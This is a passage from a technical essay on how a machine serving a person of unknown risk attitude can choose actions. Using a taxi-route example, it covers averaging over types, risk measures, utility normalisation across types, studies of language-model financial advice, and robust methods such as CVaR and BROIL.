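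The expected regret also does not show which passengers bear it. At p = 0.9, nine in ten passengers get their favourite route and the other one loses 10 on every trip. At p = 0.8, the cautious passengers get their favourite route and the tolerant majority lose 2 each.

A company might instead want to satisfy as many passengers as possible, which can lead to a different choice. At p = 0.6, route A satisfies 60 per cent of passengers with an expected regret of 4, while route B satisfies 40 per cent with an expected regret of 1.2. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for individual users, also measures how often users are satisfied. It proves that choosing one course of action for everybody never satisfies users more often than choosing for each user. The gain from choosing for each user depends on how much users disagree. But this measure gives the cautious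 passenger's loss of 10 the same weight as the tolerant passenger's loss of 2, so choosing by it can lead to a route that is worse on average.

### The 2017 study

Capponi and colleagues tested averaging on a larger problem. A taxi crosses a grid of streets, each with a mean cost and a variance, and can stop at any of three destinations, each with an uncertain reward. The passenger's θ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2. The study compared three strategies:

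- The risk-ignoring car plans as though θ were 0.
- The averaging car plans for the mean of θ under its prior and never hears from the passenger. The researchers intended it to resemble the two-phase problem, with a prior that could come from an earlier period of observation.
- In the interactive strategy, the passenger can override the car for a fixed fee, and the car learns from it when she does.

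The researchers measured each strategy's regret against the full-knowledge benchmark. They varied the prior probability of one type at a time, dividing the rest equally between the other two, and averaged the regret over the prior.

The interactive strategy always had the lowest regret and the risk-ignoring car the highest. The risk-ignoring car did better as θ = 0.01 became more probable, since 0.01 is close to the 0 it assumed, and worse as θ = 0.2 became more probable. The averaging car matched the benchmark when the prior put all its probability on one type. It did worse at intermediate priors. For example, it had more regret when all three types were equally likely than when θ = 0.01 was almost ruled out.

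Part of this ranking was guaranteed in advance. The averaging car minimises the expected score, so no other car that works alone can have a lower one. The passenger in the interactive strategy can always decline to use the override, so the best joint strategy can't do worse than averaging. The study could still show how large the differences were and how they changed with the prior.

Capponi and colleagues attribute the poor results at intermediate priors to where the mean falls among the possible types. If only 0.1 and 0.2 remain possible, the mean is 0.15, which is fairly close to both. If all three types are equally likely, the mean is 0.1033, which is far from both 0.01 and 0.2. To illustrate the effect, suppose the taxi example has a third route, C, with a mean of 41 and a variance of 60.

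| Passenger's type | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 | 34 | 36 | 41.6 |
| θ = 0.1 | 70 | 45 | 47 |
| θ = 0.2 | 110 | 55 | 53 |

Each type now has a different favourite route. If θ = 0.01 has zero prior probability, routes B and C are equally good for the mean type, and each has an expected regret of 1. If all three types are equally likely, the car takes route B and its expected regret rises to 1.33. The regret keeps rising, to 1.95, until the probability of θ = 0.01 reaches about 0.95. The car then switches to route A, and the regret falls quickly to zero. A car that ignores risk always takes route A. Its expected regret is 41 when θ = 0.01 has zero probability and 27.3 when the three types are equally likely.

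The distance between the mean and the possible types matters only when it affects the choice of route. Without route C, types 0.1 and 0.2 would both prefer B, so a car that had ruled out θ = 0.01 would have no regret, despite the difference between the two remaining types.

More generally, the hump in the middle occurs because the expected regret of any fixed route changes linearly as the prior shifts from one type to another. The averaging car takes the route with the lowest expected regret, so its own expected regret is the minimum of several straight lines. That minimum can rise and then fall, but it can't dip in the middle, and it must be zero wherever the car is certain of the type. Any machine that makes the best possible use of uncertain information will show the same pattern.

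### The cost of not knowing

Capponi and colleagues conclude that a strategy may perform poorly if it ignores outcome risk, or if it targets a person with "typical (average) characteristics". The study supports the first half of this. To assess the second half, it helps to divide regret into two parts:

regret = (best expected score without knowing the type − expected score with full knowledge) + (the strategy's expected score − best expected score without knowing the type)

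The first part of the regret comes from not knowing the person's type, and no car working alone can avoid it. The second part comes from the car's choice of strategy. With three routes and three equally likely types, the averaging car's regret of 1.33 comes entirely from not knowing the type. The risk-ignoring car's regret of 27.3 includes the same 1.33, and the other 26 comes from its strategy.

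Statisticians call the first part the *expected value of perfect information*. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for health policy modellers, defines it as the expected gain from learning every unknown quantity exactly before deciding. This gain is an upper limit on the value of any further evidence. Information has value only if it would change the decision. In the two-route example, learning the passenger's type is worth 1 per trip at p = 0.5 and 1.67 at p = 5/6.

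The averaging car falls short of the benchmark because the benchmark has information that the car lacks, and the interactive strategy does better by obtaining some of that information. So the study does not show that averaging is the wrong way to use a prior. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove a related result for assistants that can ask questions. If asking itself has no downside and the assistant considers enough possible actions, acting after an answer is never worse on average than acting at once. If the answer leaves several types possible, the assistant still weights them by their probabilities and takes the action with the best average.

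The practical warning still holds. A company that could cheaply find out what its passengers want, but instead runs cars that average over passenger types, serves them worse than it could on every trip. But the remedy is better information about each passenger, because no other way of combining the same probabilities would lower the expected regret.

Like the mean-type theorem, this defence of averaging requires correct probabilities and neutrality to type risk. It also requires scores that make sense, which are less common than one might expect.

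### Scores that break their own rules

Capponi and colleagues require both H and M to be *convex risk measures*, which satisfy three axioms. If one cost is always at least as high as another, its score must be at least as high too (monotonicity). Adding 5 minutes to every outcome must add 5 to the score (translation invariance). The score of a blend of two uncertain costs must be no higher than the same blend of their scores, so that spreading a risk is never penalized (convexity). Several of the paper's example measures violate one of these axioms.

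| Measure | Monotone | Translation invariant | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + θ × variance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value at risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected value of a curved disutility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monotonicity fails in the taxi example. For the passenger with θ = 0.05, route A scores 50, the same as a route that always takes 50 minutes. Yet route A never takes longer than 50 minutes, and half the time it takes 10. If a new bypass cut the 10-minute journeys to zero, the mean would fall to 25 and the variance would rise to 625, so the score would worsen to 56.25. When two journey times are equally likely, shortening the shorter one worsens the score if they are more than 1/θ apart, which is 20 minutes for this passenger and 100 for the tolerant one.

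The result is absurd at the higher values of θ used in the 2017 study. With θ = 0.2, route A scores 110, as bad as a journey that always takes nearly two hours. But this problem depends on how journey times are distributed. If they followed bell curves, one route could be at least as fast as another in every circumstance only if it were faster by a constant amount, and the score would then rank the two correctly.

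Financial economists know this fault well. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) notes that mean-variance efficiency "does not always prefer more to less". The paper studies a fix that lets an investor set aside part of her winnings whenever this improves the score of the rest. In the taxi example, the passenger could wait at her destination after a quick trip and count the wait as travel time. With θ = 0.05, she would stretch the 10-minute journeys to 30 minutes, which gives a mean of 40, a variance of 100 and a score of 45. Route B's score stays at 40, and the tolerant passenger's scores don't change.

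This repair halves the regret from wrongly taking route A, from 10 to 5, so the car should switch to A when p exceeds 5/7 instead of 5/6. With the repair, averaging scores over types no longer always gives the same choice as acting for the mean type. At p = 0.75, the average repaired scores are 36.75 for A and 37 for B, so A is better (lower is better). But the mean type is 0.02, whose scores the repair doesn't change, and that type prefers B, which scores 37 against 38 for A. A car that used the repaired score would therefore have to average the scores over types instead of acting for the mean type.

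Some real improvements also leave the repaired score unchanged, as *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out. For the passenger with θ = 0.05, route A would score 45 whether its good journeys took 10 minutes or 30.

Value at risk also fails when risks are combined. Suppose a journey has two legs, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of a breakdown that adds an hour. At the 95 per cent level, the value at risk for each leg is zero, because there is a 96 per cent chance of no delay. But the chance of at least one breakdown on the whole journey is 7.8 per cent, so the value at risk for the journey is 60 minutes, even though it is zero for each leg. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that value at risk can't serve as the basis of a convex measure.

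*Conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, is 48 minutes for each leg and about 62 for both together, well below the sum of 96. According to *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015), Acerbi and Tasche proved that the measure satisfies a stricter set of axioms, which includes all three above.

A machine can also combine the mean with the average of the passenger's worst half of journeys and still use the mean-type shortcut. Her score is then (1 − w) × mean + w × worst-half average, where w is between 0 and 1 and replaces θ. Route A scores 30 + 20w and route B scores 35 + 10w. Both scores are linear in w, neither can exceed the longest possible journey, and a faster journey never makes a score worse. The variance is convenient because it requires only two numbers per route, but linearity alone is no reason to prefer it.

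These faults leave one of the paper's theoretical results mostly intact. Its main theorem is that if an imaginary coordinator chooses strategies for both the passenger and the car to minimise M, the result is an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof is that if some type of passenger could lower her own score, M would fall too, so the coordinator's plan could not have been the best. This requires M to fall whenever any one type's score falls. A plain average does, for every type with a positive probability, even if the scores being averaged are computed from a mean and a variance. Value at risk may not, because it is unaffected by improvements for types beyond its chosen quantile.

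### When the risk measure is part of the type

People may also judge risk by a rule that no value of θ can express. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note that penalising variance is very common but has disputed foundations, and that they know of no set of axioms that characterises it. They instead use cumulative prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities.

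In their example, someone can take a 95 per cent chance of €20, or a bet that pays €50 with probability 0.51, pays nothing with probability 0.05 and loses €5 otherwise. The bet has the higher mean, €23.30 compared with €19, but prospect theory with its usual settings gives the safer option a higher value, 11.07 compared with 10.19. A person who subtracts θ times the variance from the mean would also choose the safer option if her θ were above about 0.006. A machine can't tell from this one choice which theory describes her, and the two theories may predict different choices next time.

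*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) built prospect theory into the type. From simulated records of two people leaving a room without colliding, the program inferred each person's rewards, how she distorted probabilities, and how many steps of "she thinks that I think" she went through. It recovered the rewards more accurately than a program designed for people indifferent to risk. The mean-type shortcut suits such types poorly because the score depends nonlinearly on the distortion of probabilities, and because averaging one and two steps of reasoning gives one and a half, which is not a possible type.

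### Advisers and their clients

Ignoring risk is a poor default for human users. In the lottery experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13 to 29 per cent were risk-neutral.

Investment advice is the best-studied case of machines serving people with different attitudes to risk. Alsabah and colleagues simulated an automated adviser that scores portfolios by mean and variance. An investor's θ could lie anywhere from 2.2 to 8.3 and could differ between three market conditions. Her choices were erratic, and each implied a value up to 3 away from her true one. The adviser asked her to choose a portfolio five times in each condition, averaged the implied values of θ, and then invested on its own. Within two years, its yearly results were very close to those of an adviser given θ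 from the start.

Five such choices don't determine θ precisely, but a small error hardly matters for portfolios. Suppose an investor's θ is 5 and the adviser's estimate is 5.8, a typical error after five choices. In the study's middle market condition, she would hold 36 per cent in stocks instead of 42, and her risk-adjusted return would fall by about 0.003 percentage points a month. The study put her cost of choosing a portfolio herself at 0.08 per cent. A taxi, by contrast, has to take either route A or route B, so a small error in θ near the tie point can make it choose the wrong one.

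Language models give advice without an explicit θ. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. For most of them, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted the advice. Age and investment horizon counted for much less, and income for very little. The weights were more even for GPT-5.4, the newest and largest of the four. An adviser that relies so heavily on one answer treats it as a nearly perfect measurement of the client's type.

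The answer is quite noisy. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a survey that asked American households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41 per cent changed their answer. The researchers gave seven language models the details of 800 of these households, changing only the answer about risk. The share of stocks the models recommended changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 for households that had changed their answer.

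To judge whether this was too much, they used a standard formula for estimating a person's true attitude from a noisy answer:

estimate = m + λ × (answer − m)

Here m is the answer that the client's age, income and other facts would predict, and λ measures how much the answer adds to those facts. If the errors are well behaved, this estimate is the mean type. The survey gives λ = 0.33, so advice should reflect only a third of any change in the answer. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this formula allows. That comparison assumes that the two answers differed only because of noise, though the financial crisis of 2008 must have changed some people's attitudes. It also assumes that, when told the answer is very reliable, the models give advice that accurately reflects how they treat attitude. If the answer is more reliable than the survey suggests, the excess shrinks, and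 for one model it nearly disappears.

Bakshi and colleagues then added a line telling the models that the answer was unreliable, and the advice became steadier. The recommended share of stocks rose from 4 to 22 per cent for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for the boldest clients. The formula pulls each client towards what her own circumstances predict, and would have raised the average share for these households by only about 2 points. The models wrongly pulled everyone towards the same middling portfolio, so a client who really wanted no risk was worse served than before. In six cases out of seven, they raised the average share by 3 to 9 points.

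A machine that averages over types also needs a prior with the right spread. Language models have risk attitudes of their own, which could distort a prior built from users they simulate. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that Llama's answers to investor questionnaires leaned towards caution and GPT's towards moderate aggression, and that assigning the models personas shifted their answers by differing amounts.

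Simulated players also vary too little. In a foraging game with predators, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated the risk preferences of players simulated by Llama 3.3 70B without personas. Their average was fairly close to the human average, 0.65 compared with 0.74, but their standard deviation was 0.19 instead of 0.33. Suppose a machine estimates a new player's preference from her choices with a typical error of 0.33. If its prior has the human spread, it should move halfway from the population average to the estimate from her choices. With the simulated spread, it would move only a quarter of the way and would treat an unusually cautious or bold person as much more ordinary than she is.

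## Comparing utilities across types

The taxi's risk-adjusted costs are in minutes, so the car can average them across types and get another number of minutes. Most utility functions have no such unit. A person's choices show which gambles she prefers, and if a function u describes those preferences, so does k × u + c, for any positive k and any c. Changing c moves the scale's zero and changing k changes its unit, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways.

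This freedom does no harm when a machine serves one known type, because every version of her utility function ranks her options the same way. It causes trouble when the machine averages over types, because whenever two types disagree, the machine has to compare the strengths of their preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that utility functions alone don't give meaning to a comparison like "Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka."

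The average depends on both c and k, but only k affects the choice, because k sets how much influence each type has. The same is true of the rewards in the mean-type theorem.

### Expected expected utility

*On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines the rule that most of these machines follow:

expected expected utility of an option = sum over types of P(type) × (the option's expected utility for that type)

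The inner expectation covers outcome risk and the outer one covers type risk. Boutilier warned that decisions made this way are sensitive to how the programmer writes down each utility function. To find conditions that would make the rule sensible, he turned to the axioms of decision theory, under which a person's choices among gambles amount to maximising expected utility.

The axioms do supply a common unit in one case, when every type agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst. If these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, the utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The machine averages these utilities over types to get each option's overall chance of the best outcome, then picks the option with the highest chance. Nobody has to choose k or c by hand, but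 the argument assumes that going from the worst outcome to the best is worth the same to every type, and no type's choices can confirm that.

Harsanyi's work on social choice suggests another way to set the unit. He imagined an impartial observer who doesn't know which member of society she will be. She can compare being the cautious passenger after 50 minutes with being the tolerant passenger after 60. If her preferences over such pairs obey the axioms, they fix the relative units. For the taxi, somebody at the company would have to supply those preferences.

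Harsanyi also proved in 1955 that if both individual and social preferences obey the axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the equally weighted sum as the target for training language models on users with different tastes. Equal weights are meaningful only after someone chooses a unit of utility for each user, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose one.

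### Three policies from the same beliefs

Suppose that travel times on both routes follow bell curves with the usual means and variances. (This is an approximation, since it gives route A a small chance of a negative travel time.) Suppose also that the passenger minimises the average of exp(aC), where C is the travel time and a is 0.02 if she is tolerant and 0.10 if she is cautious. For a bell curve,

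average of exp(aC) = exp(a × (mean + a/2 × variance))

The expression in the inner brackets is her certainty equivalent in minutes. It equals the risk-adjusted cost with θ = a/2, so routes A and B again score 34 and 36 for the tolerant passenger, and 50 and 40 for the cautious one.

The car could average these minutes, average exp(aC), or average exp(aC)/a, which makes the first minute of travel equally bad for both types. The three methods treat each passenger's own preferences identically but give her losses different weights.

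| What the car averages | Tolerant type's loss from B | Cautious type's loss from A | Car takes B if the probability of the cautious type exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents | 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| exp(aC) | 0.081 | 93.8 | 0.09% |
| exp(aC) ÷ a | 4.03 | 938 | 0.43% |

To get the last column, let q be the probability that the person is the cautious type. In the second row, for example, the routes tie when 93.8 × q = 0.081 × (1 − q).

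The differences affect ordinary decisions. If the car starts with even odds that the passenger is cautious and sees her choose route A once, the probability that she is cautious falls to 0.9 per cent, assuming Boltzmann choice on the certainty equivalents with β = 0.5. A car that averages minutes then takes A, but cars that use the other two methods take B, even though they have only seen her choose A.

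There is little reason to average exp(aC). The cautious type dominates because exp(0.10 × C) grows into the hundreds while exp(0.02 × C) stays in single figures, and neither passenger's behaviour shows that these numbers measure suffering. Dividing by a is better in principle because it rests on a disputable claim, that the first minute is equally bad for both. But the choice is not between a journey of no minutes and a journey of one. If the thirtieth minute is equally bad for both instead, the threshold rises to about 4.5 per cent. If the forty-eighth minute is equally bad for both, the threshold rises to 16.7 per cent, the same as with certainty equivalents.

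### Candidate scales

Certainty equivalents in minutes or money have the advantage that k and c cancel out, so the sure journey that matches route A for the cautious passenger takes 50 minutes however the programmer writes the utility function. In this example, they also add up over independent trips. If the car has to pick one route for two such trips, both passengers' certainty equivalents double and the threshold stays at 16.7 per cent, whereas the threshold for exp(aC) falls from 0.09 to 0.002 per cent. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) confirms that any certainty equivalent built from the mean and a fixed penalty on the variance adds up over independent gambles.

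The objection to this scale is that a minute or a dollar may not matter equally to everyone. If the cautious passenger is cautious because she loses pay when late, a minute may matter more to her than to the tolerant passenger. A scale in dollars favours the type that cares least about a dollar, since a passenger of that type would pay the most to get her way.

The axioms suggest scaling utilities by a shared best and worst outcome, which works well when outcomes have natural limits. Travel times have no natural maximum, so somebody has to choose which journey counts as the worst. If the best journey takes no time and the worst takes 60 minutes, the car switches to B when the probability of the cautious type exceeds 13 per cent. The threshold rises to 58 per cent if the worst journey takes 90 minutes, and to 93 per cent if it takes 120. A two-hour journey is so bad for the cautious type that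 the difference between A and B almost vanishes by comparison.

Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty when they combine several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that scaling each reward by its range requires knowing the range in advance. Its method instead scores each response against the others in the same batch. Range scaling gave similar results on the two pairs of rewards where the researchers tried it.

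Other scales use only the options on offer. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes one normalisation that fixes a utility function's maximum and minimum and another that fixes its maximum and mean. If the mean is the value of choosing at random, the second amounts to normalised regret, which Trinh and colleagues used to decide when a robot had seen enough. *Statistical normalization methods* argues for a third, which gives every utility function the same variance, as the most plausible way to give all individuals or theories "equal say".

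With only two routes, all three normalisations give the same rule. They make the gap in utility between the better and worse route equal for each type, so the car takes the route preferred by the type whose probability is above 50 per cent. As with the robot's stopping rule, a loss of 10 then counts for no more than a loss of 2.

If route C is available again, with its mean of 41 and variance of 60, the car should still never take it, because it is worse than B for both of these types. But C is much worse than B for the tolerant type, so including it shrinks the gap between A and B on her normalised scale. Under all three methods, the threshold drops from 50 per cent to about 20, so adding C can change whether the car takes A or B.

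These methods need no agreement about what a minute is worth, and they stop a type from dominating just because a programmer wrote its utilities in large numbers. But normalising can introduce a bias. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that when language models learn from groups of responses that mix users with different preferences, normalising rewards within each group biases learning towards majority preferences and preferences that are easier to learn.

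Even simple linear preferences require a choice of scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's priorities as a list of weights, scaled so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1, and points out that the two versions describe the same preferences. Either scale works for learning one person's priorities, but the choice matters when averaging across types. For example, a passenger might care only about time, or equally about time and tolls. The first type has weights of 1 and 0 on both scales. The second has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 if the weights add up to 1, but about 0.71 and 0.71 if their squares do. A machine that averages the two types' utilities therefore gives the second type 41 per cent more influence if it uses squares.

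### Random risk aversion and changing plans

Financial mathematicians have studied certainty equivalents in the most detail, for investors unsure of their own attitude to risk. Desmettre and Steffensen (2023), in *Equilibrium investment with random risk aversion*, proposed that such an investor should maximise the average of her certainty equivalents over the possible levels of risk aversion. With exponential utility, she does this by replacing the unknown risk aversion with its mean, as the taxi does. With power utility, the usual choice in finance and the formula behind the earlier $60 gamble, she may later want to change the plan she made at the start.

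Suppose, for example, that her risk aversion, γ, is either 1 or 9 with equal probability. Stocks earn 6 per cent a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and cash earns nothing. She will spend the money in thirty years. Among plans that keep a constant share in stocks, holding 150 per cent of her wealth in stocks, partly with borrowed money, gives the highest average certainty equivalent. If γ is 1, this plan is as good as a sure 3.9 times her starting wealth. If γ is 9, it is about as bad as losing everything. The average is 1.9 times her starting wealth, and no compromise comes near it because the gain in dollars if γ is 1 is so large.

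With ten years left, the same calculation recommends only 32 per cent in stocks, so she would drop her original plan without learning anything new about her risk aversion or the market. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The recommendation changes because the bold self's certainty equivalent grows much larger than the cautious self's over a long period and dominates the average, whereas over a short period the two stay close and count about equally.

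Desmettre and Steffensen look instead for an *equilibrium*, a plan that she never has a reason to depart from as long as she expects to follow it later. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for it. At each moment she invests as if γ were an average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability times its certainty equivalent. In the example, she starts with 38 per cent in stocks and ends with 30, the share that suits the mean γ of 5. Her average certainty equivalent is 1.35 times her starting wealth, well below 1.9, but the cautious self now roughly breaks even instead of losing everything.

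This solution also has oddities. *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2024) proved that, under technical conditions, it has only one equilibrium of a standard kind. Cheng and colleagues relaxed the conditions and found that there may be infinitely many if the mean of γ is infinite. They also show that shifting probability towards higher values of γ doesn't always make the investor invest less in stocks. One reason is that a more cautious self has a lower certainty equivalent, so that self counts for less in the average.

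De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, trace the inconsistency to the nonlinear step that turns expected utilities into certainty equivalents. Some earlier researchers avoided this step by averaging the utilities directly. An average of expected utilities is itself an expected utility, so the plans are consistent, but the result again depends on the units chosen for each utility function. With power utility, a designer choosing between these two methods can have consistent plans or an average that doesn't depend on how the utility functions are written, but not both.

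### Does averaging respect attitudes to risk?

Philosophers study a similar problem, in which someone is unsure which moral theory or standard of value is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) show in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* that the ordinary average is neutral towards this uncertainty even if every standard considered is risk-averse.

Their example carries over to the taxi. Suppose we know that the passenger has θ = 0.05, but not whether she minds tolls. A toll road always takes 35 minutes. Its cost to her is 35 if she doesn't mind the toll and 55 if she does. A free road takes 35 or 55 minutes, depending on traffic. Each possibility has probability one half, so each road has an even chance of costing her 35 or 55. The mean is 45 and the variance is 100, which adds a penalty of 5 if the variance is counted. Dietrich and Jabarian describe four ways to average, which differ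 in where they apply the penalty.

| Method | Where the risk penalty applies | Toll road | Free road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Traffic only | 45 | 50 |
| Ex-post | Nowhere | 45 | 45 |
| Ex-ante | Traffic and type | 50 | 50 |
| Reverse | Type only | 50 | 45 |

The ordinary average, which is the standard method, scores the toll road 5 higher, although both roads offer the same chances of the same costs and every type under consideration dislikes that kind of gamble. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defended the ex-ante method on the grounds that it uses the decision maker's own beliefs about the right attitude to risk instead of imposing one.

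Their argument is strongest for someone who is uncertain about her own values. A woman choosing a pension may not know what she will care about at 70, so she faces a real gamble. But a taxi passenger knows whether she minds tolls, so the toll road is not a gamble for her. Penalizing that route would apply her dislike of risk to the car's uncertainty about her preferences. The standard method suits her better, unless the company has another reason to be cautious about her type.

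In the original example with routes A and B, the ex-ante method does not change the minutes scale. Both types agree on how bad a journey of any known length is and differ only in how they judge gambles, so the standard and ex-ante methods both give the average certainty equivalent. The ex-post and reverse methods compare 30 minutes with 35 and always choose A, which ignores both types' dislike of risk.

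Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the methods agree if and only if the decision maker is certain that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes. This condition holds if the car treats exp(aC) as the true badness of a journey. But a 50-minute journey then counts as 148 units bad for the cautious passenger and 2.7 for the tolerant one. Harsanyi thought that utilities inferred from choices among gambles do measure value. Amartya Sen objected that they are only one of many numerical descriptions of the same preferences, and Dietrich and Jabarian side with him.

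### One person's possible types

A defender of averaging can reply that the types are different guesses about the car's one passenger, so the car isn't weighing Alice against Bob. Dietrich and Jabarian allow that comparisons are easier to justify between standards of a similar kind, such as two that differ only in how heavily they penalize inequality. The taxi's types differ only in a, and they have the same preferences about sure journeys.

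Similarity between types is not enough to make their utilities comparable. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues point out that even a single investor's utilities at two levels of risk aversion are on scales that can't be compared directly. The two passengers in the three-scale calculation are as alike as types can be, and their thresholds still ranged from 0.09 to 16.7 per cent. The reply also needs the premise that losing a minute for certain is equally bad for the passenger whichever type she is. This is quite believable for one commuter with one job and one daily timetable, and it supports using certainty equivalents. It is less believable if her attitude to risk is tied to something else the car has no information about, such as whether she loses pay for being late.

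The reply also weakens the case for equal variance. Giving everyone an equal say is a matter of fairness among people who exist. If the passenger is tolerant, no cautious passenger exists for the car to treat unfairly by giving her preferences little weight.

That changes when a company runs the same policy for thousands of passengers with the same record. If 10 per cent of them are cautious, the cautious type is a group of real customers rather than a guess about one person, and the unit the company picks decides how much their losses count relative to everyone else's. *Robust decisions for heterogeneous agents via certainty equivalents* (Balter and Schweizer, 2024) studies a planner in this position, who calculates each person's certainty equivalent and then applies a second utility function to the results. This second function can give extra weight to the people who do worst.

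## Being cautious about which type the person is

Balter and Schweizer's planner can give extra weight to the people who do worst. A machine that serves one person can similarly give extra weight to those of her possible types it would serve badly. One reason to do so is that her type stays fixed, so a mistake about it doesn't average out over time. If the car wrongly takes a cautious passenger along route A, she loses 10 on every trip.

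### Rules that look at the bad cases

Each of these rules replaces the plain average of the scores with something more cautious:

- The *worst-case* rule judges a route by its highest score for any possible type.
- *Value at risk* at the 85 per cent level judges a route by the lowest figure that its score has at least an 85 per cent chance of not exceeding.
- *Conditional value at risk* at the 90 per cent level judges a route by its average score over the worst 10 per cent of the probability.
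- *Minimax regret* finds each route's largest regret for any type and takes the route for which that figure is smallest.

Suppose the car gives the cautious type, θ = 0.05, a probability of 10 per cent.

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 35.6 | 36.4 | A |
| Value at risk, 85% | 34 | 36 | A |
| Conditional value at risk, 90% | 50 | 40 | B |
| Worst case | 50 | 40 | B |
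| Minimax regret | 10 | 2 | B |

Value at risk at the 85 per cent level depends only on the tolerant type, who has 90 per cent of the probability. The car therefore takes route A, and would do so even if A scored 5,000 for the cautious type. At the 95 per cent level, the value at risk is 50 for A and 40 for B, so the car takes B.

In this example, the first four rules all amount to choosing a value of θ. A route's score never falls as θ rises, because variance is never negative, so the most cautious type always has the worst score. The worst-case car therefore acts for the largest θ on its list. With conditional value at risk at 90 per cent, the car acts for the average θ, here 0.05, over the most cautious 10 per cent of the probability distribution. Minimax regret doesn't amount to choosing a value of θ, because the type with the largest regret depends on the route.

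The rules also respond differently to evidence. With conditional value at risk at 90 per cent, the car takes B if the probability of the cautious type is above 1.7 per cent, a tenth of the threshold for the plain average. If the car starts with even odds and sees the passenger choose A once, that probability falls to 0.9 per cent, and the car takes A. The worst-case and minimax-regret cars would still take B after watching her choose A a hundred times, because they use only the list of possible types. Under Boltzmann choice no type's probability ever reaches zero, so no type ever leaves that list.

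Choosing at random can reduce the largest regret. If the car takes A on one trip in six and B on the rest, the average regret is 1.67 for either type. The averaging car has the same expected regret at its worst prior, which gives the tolerant type a probability of 5/6.

### Robust optimisation with sampled rewards

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) explained why the worst case is a poor guide when the type space is large. Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on each kind of ground. If any weights are allowed, the worst case puts all the weight on the one feature for which the robot's behaviour differs most from hers, even if her demonstrations make those weights extremely unlikely. Brown and Niekum instead calculated the value at risk of the robot's regret over the posterior. Trinh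 and colleagues later used the same measure to decide when a robot could stop watching.

That measure is useful for checking a given policy, but finding the policy with the best value at risk is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoided this difficulty by using conditional value at risk. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

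λ × average value + (1 − λ) × average value in the worst tail

At λ = 1 this is the plain average, and at λ = 0 it depends only on the tail. In the taxi example, with a 90 per cent level and a 10 per cent chance of the cautious type, the car takes B unless λ is above 0.93.

BROIL first draws many reward functions from the posterior (2,000 in the paper's experiments). It then describes each policy by its discounted visits to each state, as in the proof of the mean-type theorem, but counts them separately for each action. The total visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. A policy's value under any sampled reward function is linear in these visits.

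The tail is harder to handle, because which reward functions belong to it depends on the policy. BROIL uses a formula that finds the tail average without sorting the values:

tail average = the largest value, over all σ, of [σ − average shortfall below σ ÷ (1 − α)]

Here α is the level, and the shortfall is the amount by which a value falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose α = 0.8 for route A, and costs are written as negative values, so the route is worth −34 to the tolerant type and −50 to the cautious one. At σ = −34, the cautious type has a shortfall of 16 and the tolerant type has none. The average shortfall is 1.6, and the formula gives −34 − 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = −42. Any other σ gives a lower figure. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since the worst fifth of the probability is half cautious and half tolerant, and the average of −50 and −34 is −42.

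The problem is now a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Solving it gives the visits and σ together. Dividing the visits for each action in a state by the total visits to that state then gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

### What the robust methods achieved

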